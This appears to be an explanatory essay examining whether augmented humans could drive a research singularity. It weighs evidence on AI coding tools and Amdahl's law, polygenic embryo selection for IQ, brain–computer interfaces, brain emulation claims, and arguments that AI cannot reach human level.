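### From code written to software released

A pull request is still only a step towards a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents shrink at nearly every step towards a release:

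| What developers produced | Output with all three kinds of AI tool, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but people didn't use new apps more overall, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. Attracting users matters less for AI research, because a laboratory's own tools don't need customers, but someone still has to decide what to build and whether it works.

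Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes them poor substitutes for each other. If the two start with equal weight and human effort stays the same, even an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only about 26 per cent. People can raise it further by spending the time they save on the later stages.

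### Amdahl's law

The best case for moving time in this way follows a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for machines with several processors. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a programmer spends ten hours on a change, eight of them writing code and two deciding what to write and checking the result. If AI writes the code instantly, the job takes two hours, which is five times faster. If AI does 95 per cent of the job instantly, half an hour is left, which is twenty times faster. Licklider's 85 per cent would have limited him to a speedup of about 6.7 times.

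This explains why Engelbart's loop need not speed up without limit. If his laboratory's first tool makes the eight hours of writing ten times faster, the laboratory works 3.6 times as fast, which greatly helps it make the second tool. A second tenfold improvement makes the laboratory only another 35 per cent faster, and a third adds less than 4 per cent, so each tool helps less in making the next.

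AI tools also change the rest of a programmer's job. Programmers have to explain the task to the AI and correct its mistakes, and if this takes more time than the AI saves, they end up slower, as developers in a 2025 trial did. Researchers found that pull requests with one company's AI label took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author.

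People may also skip the slow work of reviewing code. *On Autopilot?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People there still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of code. Less checking immediately allows faster development, whether or not the AI has become reliable enough to work without it.

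Amdahl's law can also underestimate productivity gains, because people may use more of whatever has become easier to produce. A researcher who can generate code effortlessly might test ten versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. If coding were half of the job and couldn't replace any of the other half, researchers would use at most twice as much code. Yet Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code in spring 2026 as they had before 2025. He infers that coding agents had made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

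Kwa concedes that the gain could be less than twofold if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or if much of the new code is barely useful, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The GitHub figures support these doubts, since developers there wrote 17 times as many lines of code for 1.3 times as many releases. But code for an experiment can be useful even if nobody releases it, so research may gain more than commercial software does.

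### Whether augmented people could set off a singularity

AI research might become much faster even while people still do some of the work, which is a reason to doubt the view that their involvement rules out a singularity. If people did only 5 per cent of the research and there were enough chips for all the experiments, a year's progress would at first take about 18 days.

But that pace wouldn't last if the number of researchers and their share of the work stayed the same. With the economists' return to research of 1, and if twice the effort finds improvements twice as fast, the twentyfold speed-up would disappear once algorithms had become twenty times more efficient. That would take about ten months, compared with two years and nine months at the old pace of one tripling a year. Afterwards, progress would be slower than before the speed-up began. If AI did all the research, each gain in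 efficiency would in effect add researchers, and the faster pace would continue.

The opposing view is that the human share of the work will shrink, because augmented researchers are working to reduce it. They also have more to gain as they get closer to full automation. Increasing AI's share from 50 to 51 per cent moves the maximum speedup from 2 to 2.04 times, but increasing it from 98 to 99 per cent moves the maximum from 50 to 100 times. A company therefore has a strong incentive to automate the last few human tasks that delay everything else. On this view, augmentation speeds up full automation and then stops being a separate route to a singularity.

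Licklider expected something similar, conceding that machines alone would probably do most thinking in the distant future. He saw the partnership between people and computers as temporary, though it might last 10 years or 500. He had already noticed that in some automated systems the remaining people were there "more to help than to be helped".

AI reviewers spread rapidly at the company that He and colleagues studied, which favours the second view, since humans were supposed to be the ones checking code. But the company adopted them because its staff couldn't keep up, so their spread doesn't show that they check code as well as people do. Choosing research problems and abandoning bad ideas may be even harder to automate, judging by the agents that failed to write acceptable conference papers. If people still have to do those tasks, AI tools could bring a few years of very fast progress and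 then a plateau.

Both views imply that people with AI tools can't sustain an acceleration while they do a fixed share of the research at their usual speed. They could set off a singularity by building an AI that takes over their share, but AI would then be the trigger. Otherwise, they would have to get better or faster at their share.

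## Selecting and editing embryos for intelligence

People might be better at research if more of them inherited genetic variants that favour high intelligence. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm outside the body, often produces several embryos. American companies already sell tests that rank these embryos by predicted IQ. Choosing the top-ranked embryo raises a child's expected IQ by a few points. Much larger gains would require breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory, or editing many genes at once.

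### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists estimate their effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score counts the variants that a person or embryo carries and gives more weight to those with a stronger link to the trait. A clinic can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, calculate the scores, and transfer the highest-scoring embryo to the womb.

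The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

gain in IQ points = expected maximum of *n* draws × √(share of variance explained) × 15 / √2

The expected maximum is how far, on average, the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The share of variance explained is how much of the variation in people's IQs the score predicts, and 15 points is the standard deviation of IQ. The division by √2 is needed because the embryos are siblings and share half the variance in scores, so parents can select only on the other half.

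With ten embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 15/1.41, or about 5 points. Other inputs give:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Selecting from ten times as many embryos increases the gain in intelligence by only about 60 per cent. Better polygenic scores help more, but a score that explains four times as much of the variance only doubles the gain.

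In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) checked this kind of formula with simulated embryos. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random, generated artificial offspring, and ranked them with a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The best of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above average. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the best was about 2.5 points above average.

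Individual results would vary widely around these averages. In a more optimistic example, Karavani and colleagues assumed a score good enough to raise the expected IQ of an average couple's child to 106. The child's actual IQ could still be anywhere from about 88 to 125, with roughly a one-in-four chance of being below 100.

### Why parents would gain less than the formula predicts

A score usually predicts differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early scores partly picked up on variants that happened to be common in well-off families, which doesn't help to choose between embryos from one family. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for years of education explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5 per cent among siblings, and almost none among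 people of colour. The drop from 15 to 5 per cent cuts the gain from selection by about 40 per cent.

Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, which discusses the 2019 study, lists further reasons the gain could be smaller. Some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. If the best of ten fails and the parents use the second-best, the expected gain falls by about a third, from 5.2 IQ points to 3.4. Parents may also want to select for health or height, and if they give equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait, the gain in IQ falls to 3.6 points. Many couples have only two or three viable embryos, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026).

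### What companies claim and what others have confirmed

In September 2026, the company Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it said would let parents "optimize" for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't use the test would rarely get the worst one, so the relevant gain is half as large, about 7 points, or 5 with five embryos. Turley (2021) criticised an earlier sales argument for the same reason. Parents were asked to imagine choosing between an embryo scoring in the top fifth and one in the bottom fifth, but the chance of having exactly those two is less than 3 per cent.

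Nucleus says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. With that figure, the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is correct if the 19 per cent is. A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, found that Nucleus's evidence did not establish that its service could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

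Another company's researchers have published a similar result in a peer-reviewed journal. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, their genetic score explained about 13 per cent of the variance in a 13-question reasoning test. A test this short measures ability imprecisely, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 21 per cent. The gain from choosing among ten embryos is 5.8 points without the correction and 7.4 with it. The correction makes sense, because a test's random errors aren't differences in ability, but it relies on an estimate of their size.

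The researchers kept their method secret because the score is a commercial product. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the researchers disclosed it, and the editor admitted that nobody could independently verify how much the score predicts. The score had only about two-thirds of its usual effect among African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7 points to less than 5.

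The sceptical *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that choosing among ten embryos could add at most 6 IQ points, and *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for more powerful techniques, also gives about 6. The companies' claims do not differ wildly from these estimates, but all of these figures are predictions. The review *Foretelling the Future* notes that most data on this kind of screening come from models rather than births, and it will be many years before anyone can give an IQ test to a large group of adults who were selected as embryos.

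### Breeding several generations in a laboratory

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) predicted that selection on its own would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Its estimates of the gains were higher than later ones. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which assumes that a genetic score could capture nearly all the relevant genetic differences between siblings.

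They thought another technology could make the changes very large. Stem cells can in principle develop into eggs and sperm, so embryos could have offspring without first growing into people. Repeated, or "iterated", embryo selection would work as follows:

1. Read the DNA of many embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
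3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Five rounds at a constant 5 points each would add 25 points in under three years, but the gains would probably shrink because each round uses up some of the variation that the score can detect. The score would also become less accurate, because many of the variants it counts don't affect intelligence themselves but are usually inherited along with others that do, and repeated crossing separates the two. No one knows whether the effects of thousands of variants would still add up in a person with far more of the favourable ones than anybody has ever had.

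Shulman and Bostrom also point out the danger of inbreeding. To avoid it, a laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful variants. The children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which might put many people off.

The main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, is making the eggs and sperm. Scientists can already make mouse eggs. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) recounts that in 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups that later had pups of their own. His experiment shows that the second and third steps can work in an animal, although he wasn't selecting for anything.

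Work with human cells is much further behind. Conception, an American start-up that works with Hayashi, announced in June 2026 that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown these into miniature ovaries containing early egg cells, but it has not yet grown the eggs to maturity. Its chief executive said that a lot of work remained before the company would consider clinical trials (Raj, 2026, *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*).

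Researchers in Oregon produced human embryos by another method. They put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs discard half their chromosomes, and fertilised them. Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana* reports that about 9 per cent of the 82 eggs developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos. All of those embryos had chromosome errors that would have prevented a healthy birth. The senior researcher thought it would take at least a decade to make the method safe. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method would be a poor way to produce the hundreds of embryos that repeated selection requires.

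Lab-grown sperm are no closer to practical use. *Espermatozoides cultivados en laboratorio* (Infobae, 2026) describes an animal experiment that produced early male reproductive cells from stem cells, but none matured. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) reports that researchers still see scientific and safety problems with claims to have made human sperm in the laboratory.

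### Editing many genes at once

Selection is limited to the combinations of genes that chance produces. Gene editing could in principle put favourable variants into an embryo without repeated rounds of breeding.

Intelligence is hard to edit because each genetic variant has such a small effect. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the DNA, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 39 per cent. Editors would also have to know which variants affect intelligence. Editing a variant that is merely inherited alongside one of these would achieve nothing, although it could still be used to select embryos.

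Scientists have made dozens of edits in pigs bred as organ donors by editing cells in a dish and then cloning them. The edits disable or add particular genes, so breeders can check whether they worked. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of children from edited embryos. He had targeted a single gene, and he went to prison for the work. Nobody has shown that editing can raise a person's intelligence. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*.

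### How long one turn of the loop takes

It is doubtful that each gain from embryo selection would speed up the next, although more intelligent people could presumably do better research on it. A child selected today would start doing research after about 25 years, and a higher IQ would hardly shorten that time. If selection added 7 IQ points in each generation, the total gain after a century would be about 28 points. This would be a great change in human ability, but the fourth gain would take as long as the first.

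Smarter researchers could try to increase the gain per generation instead, but choosing among ten embryos limits that gain. Depending on how heritable intelligence is, even a perfect polygenic score would add only about 13 to 15 IQ points, roughly twice what companies claim today. Robin Hanson raises a similar objection to augmentation in general, arguing that further improvements will get harder and harder once people have used the easy ways to increase human intelligence.

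One reply is that small gains can matter a great deal if enough people have them. If IQ follows a bell curve, raising everyone's by 7 points would roughly quadruple the number of people above 145. If such people make a large share of scientific discoveries, research could speed up considerably even with little change in the average person.

Selecting embryos for intelligence works only if most parents do it. According to Exame, IVF accounted for 2.8 per cent of American births in 2024. If all of those children had gained 7 IQ points, the number of children born that year with IQs above 145 would have risen by about 9 per cent. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, prohibit selection for intelligence. It is legal in the United States, but the main professional body for fertility doctors says clinics shouldn't use polygenic screening yet. Cheaper IVF could allow more parents to select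 embryos, but the children would still take 25 years to become researchers.

Repeated selection and editing are better candidates for setting off a singularity, because one large gain in intelligence might matter more than many rounds of slow improvement. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested that repeated selection and copying human brains into computers might be the only forms of augmentation strong enough to affect how safely people develop AGI. The institute was unsure whether the effect would be good, since more intelligent people might be wiser about AGI but might also build it sooner.

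Even on optimistic assumptions, children selected as embryos for intelligence would start research after 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median for AGI. If scientists could make safe human eggs and sperm by 2036 and spent three years on repeated selection, the first children would be born around 2040 and start research around 2065. A child selected by today's methods would start in about 2052.

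## Brain implants and brain emulation

Unlike embryo selection, a brain implant could in principle help someone who is already a researcher. Vinge included close links between people and computers among his routes to a singularity. Whole-brain emulation is more radical, since it would run a copy of a person's brain on a computer.

### How an implant decodes speech

A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a machine. The most accurate ones use electrodes that surgeons place inside the cortex, close enough to single neurons to pick up their electrical pulses.

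Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a 45-year-old man has used at home. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and can no longer move or speak clearly. The device works in four steps:

1. While he tries to speak, four arrays of 64 electrodes each record from the area of cortex that controls the muscles of speech.
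2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the sounds of English.
3. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out.

The device decodes the movements he attempts, much as a keyboard registers completed ones, and does not read his thoughts. To move a cursor, he imagines moving his hand.

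Over nearly two years, he used the system for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. In tests with set sentences, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of words right when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, he reached 50 a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy.

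### Restoring abilities and enhancing them

Few people have had such implants. A review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, found 15 studies of electrodes inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company said that month that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can lead to permission to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, and Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment, but none for healthy people who want to think better.

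Healthy people have little reason to volunteer for brain implants, as published communication speeds show. The speech figures come mostly from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, and the ordinary typing figures come from The New York Times (2024). Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own claims, which are weaker evidence than peer-reviewed results.

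| Task | With an implant | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 56 words a minute in daily use; 78 in a test with a 1,024-word vocabulary | About 160 in conversation |
| Typing | Up to 40 words a minute, according to Neuralink | 51 on average; 120 for a few people |
| Moving a cursor | 2.9 bits a second in Card's study; 8 to 10 for several Neuralink participants | 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Neuralink |

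A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the cursor figures combine speed with accuracy. The figures also depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, for example, measured only about 5 bits a second for an ordinary mouse.

The man in Card's study communicates slightly faster than an average person types, but at about a third of the speed of conversation. One Neuralink participant beat the company's average for mouse users within a week. That is remarkable for someone who can't use his hands, but a healthy person can do as well with a mouse and no brain surgery.

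### Whether people need a faster connection

Musk argues for going further because he thinks people have a "bandwidth problem". In his view, communicating through the fingers is too slow, and a faster link to the brain would let people work in symbiosis with AI.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that fingers don't limit how fast people produce information. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

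People aren't much faster at tasks that need little movement. Someone solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first has to memorise which of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements it is in. A record holder memorised these 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. The senses collect around a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and say he might as well use a telephone.

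By their method, the man in Card's study communicates at under 5 bits a second (56 words per minute × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character ÷ 60 seconds), and this is evidently fast enough for him to work full time.

Ten bits a second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) explains that speech carries about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds, but about 13 at the level of words. All these rates are tiny compared with those of computer networks.

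The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which make up most of research.

Angle makes a different objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A licence plate contains only a few characters, but a camera needs far more pixels than that to read it. An implant may likewise need many electrodes to detect a simple decision. Angle runs a company that makes high-data-rate implants, so he has an interest here, but the point is sound. It justifies better recording but doesn't imply that people would think faster.

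Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans that never reaches the muscles. But Jiang doubts that more electrodes would let people transmit it, because a decoder that reads more of the brain also picks up words that the user considers and rejects, or reads silently. The user still has to choose which words to send, and attention and working memory limit how fast anyone can do that. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could bypass the limit.

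How fast a person can output words may hardly matter for research. Someone typing 120 words a minute for eight hours would produce 57,600 words, and a researcher who writes 1,000 words a day uses less than 2 per cent of that. If typing takes up a tenth of the working day, by Amdahl's law an implant that made it instantaneous would speed up the researcher's work by only 11 per cent.

An implant would do more if it improved memory, attention or judgement, but the trials of speech and cursor control weren't designed to do that. Jiang thinks stimulating the brain may help people learn faster, but argues that nobody could simply upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the player's own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether an implant could write factual knowledge into the brain, which would be more useful to a scientist.

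### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

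The usual plan has three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope.
2. **Tracing.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
3. **Simulating.** A program calculates how activity spreads through the connectome, and a real or virtual body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

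Scientists have completed the first two steps for a worm and a fruit fly. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* puts the human brain at over 85 billion neurons, which gives these ratios:

| Animal | Neurons | Human neurons for each of the animal's | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 280 million | Complete | Models reproduce specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | 510,000 | Complete | Models reproduce the activity of some known circuits |
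| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 | Incomplete | No emulation of the whole brain |

The fly figure, from *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), covers a male fly's whole central nervous system. MIT's McGovern Institute says an earlier map of a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists and many volunteers six years, and reports an estimate that mapping a mouse's brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

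Tracing neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 a neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, tracing a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.5 trillion. Actual costs today would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

Brain simulation is less advanced than it appears, because a network can be as large as a human brain without closely resembling one. Researchers have already run networks approaching that size on large clusters of chips, but they used highly simplified neurons and had no map of a human brain's wiring to copy.

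### What the wiring leaves out

An electron microscope shows where neurons connect, but it shows very little about the molecules that determine whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly. These molecules include the chemical that a neuron releases, the receptors that detect it, and the channels that control how easily the next neuron fires.

Two brains with identical wiring can behave differently because the same connection may excite a neuron in one brain and inhibit it in the other. For example, if neurons A and B both excite neuron C, C fires when they are active together, but if B inhibits C, C may stay silent. A wiring map leaves out this difference, the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits work, and the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs.

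Recordings from a living brain could supply some of the missing values, but no method can yet record more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once and detect every pulse. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1.4 per cent of the brain. Scientists also rarely have recordings and a wiring map from the same individual. They have had the wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and still can't fully predict what its 302 neurons will do.

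### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly controlled by a simulated brain. According to Carboncopies, its chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

The brain model, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, came from a 2024 *Nature* paper. The link to a virtual body was new, but Eon hadn't released it when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

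Some evidence supports the brain model. Futurism reports that it predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, but the passage Futurism quotes from the paper concerns feeding. When the researchers activated taste neurons in the model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start eating. A model could do this well without being able to form memories or navigate.

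*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises the questions of how the brain controlled the body when Eon seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and whether the simulation contained the pattern of activity a real fly uses to track its heading. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

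After researchers published the male fly's wiring diagram in September, programmers connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. In the Beat Saber demonstration, the creator had trained the system so heavily on one song that it barely used visual input and couldn't play other songs.

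A video can't show how much of a virtual fly's behaviour comes from the wiring and how much from the surrounding software. One simple check would be to scramble the connections. If the fly walked just as well afterwards, the wiring wasn't responsible. A harder test would be to switch off the same neurons in the model and in living flies and compare the results. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to adopt standard tests that include such interventions. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, but the McGovern Institute estimates that mapping the wiring alone will take much longer.

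### Why only an emulation could multiply

People with implants could do the research that improves implants, but as with embryo selection, it is doubtful whether each gain would speed up the next. Neuralink operated on its first participant in January 2024, and it took almost three years to get permission for a pivotal trial in people with severe disabilities. Regulators would probably want stronger evidence of safety before allowing the operation in healthy people, and some improved versions would require another operation.

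An implant also leaves the brain running at its usual speed. Jiang notes that mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, while their main rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies, perhaps because the brain has to coordinate its timing with the muscles. Nobody can copy a researcher who has an implant, so getting a second one means educating another person and operating on them.

A faithful emulation of a researcher could do whatever that person does at a desk, and it would be a computer file. Zheng and Meister estimate that describing the strength of every connection in a human brain would take about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. A company could copy the file as often as it liked, and each copy would start with the original's training. If computers could run the copies ten times faster than a brain, each would do a decade of thinking in a year. As Chalmers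 points out, a more accurate copy is no more intelligent, but a million fast copies of a good researcher might not need to be. The copies would face the same shortage of chips for experiments as automated AI researchers.

Several things would have to be true before any of this could happen:

- An emulated worm or fly would have to pass tests that its makers hadn't used to tune it, so that researchers knew which biological details to copy.
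- The emulation would have to learn. A copy that couldn't form new memories would be of little use in a research project that lasted more than a day.
- Scanning and tracing would have to work on a brain with 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, at a price somebody could pay.
- The emulation would have to run at human speed or faster for no more than a researcher's salary. For mammal-sized simulations, the main hardware limits are memory and the links between chips, so faster processors alone wouldn't be enough.

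AI software already does much of the tracing, and more capable AI could help with the other problems. Rapid progress in AI would therefore make emulation possible sooner, but by then AI might be doing the research that people wanted emulations for.

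## Arguments that the technology will never be capable enough

Brain emulation is a distant prospect largely because nobody knows enough about how brains work. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the same ignorance would hold back AI. Others have since looked for mathematical limits on AI, and some claim to have proved that machines can't reach human-level intelligence. These arguments often rule out less than they seem to, because even if people can't build human-level AI by a certain date or method, they might still build it later or in another way.

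### The complexity brake

Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* in answer to Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they said that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They called this effect the complexity brake. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps:

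1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which the complexity brake makes unlikely.
4. Duplicating a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave.
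5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and the complexity brake slows it too.

Kurzweil replied the same month that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen thought, because the genome contains its design. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. That limits how much there is to discover, but discovering it could still be hard. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, isn't yet fully predictable.

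*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) rejected the fourth step, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. That was too optimistic, because a wiring map leaves out details that an emulation needs. Progress in AI supports Cannon's broader claim that a singularity doesn't require understanding. Companies train neural networks without a map of the brain and without knowing in detail how the finished networks work.

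Allen and Greaves's view of brain science has held up well, though it now applies more to brain emulation and memory implants than to AI. They were wrong that AI research was unlikely to improve quickly. Their forecast for 2045 can't be tested for another nineteen years. They accepted that such a singularity "might one day occur", in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*.

The complexity brake could still slow AI research as the easier ideas run out. AI Impacts objected that the essay gave no measure of progress to judge this by. The economists' return to research is such a measure, and their value of 1 allows for ideas getting harder to find.

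### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer who collects examples of situations and of what people did in them, and who wants a program that responds as people would. They make the engineer's task as easy as they can:

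- The examples contain no errors or bias.
- The engineer can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program exists and fits into the available memory.
- The method needs to work only some of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than chance.

Suppose a situation allows 1,000 responses, and people might give 50 of them. A program that picks at random will seem human 5 per cent of the time, and the engineer's program has to beat that by a small margin.

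The theorem is that this task is intractable, meaning the time it takes grows impossibly fast as the situations become more complex. For example, if each extra bit of information doubled the time, a 100-bit situation would take about a quadrillion times as long as a 50-bit one.

The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. Someone receives pairs of inputs and outputs and must determine whether a short program predicts every output perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The engineer's learning method would make this easy, because one could train it on some of the pairs and test the result on others. If the result beat chance, the short program must exist. No fast method can solve Hirahara's problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's method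 can't exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this proof. The pairs in Hirahara's problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of codes designed to be unbreakable. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, and it might do so while failing on codes. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

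The same reasoning would also prove that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, although neural networks do this well. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Photographs have a regular structure, and so does much of what people do, such as playing chess moves that follow the rules. A learning method suited to that structure can succeed even when a general search would take too long to be practical.

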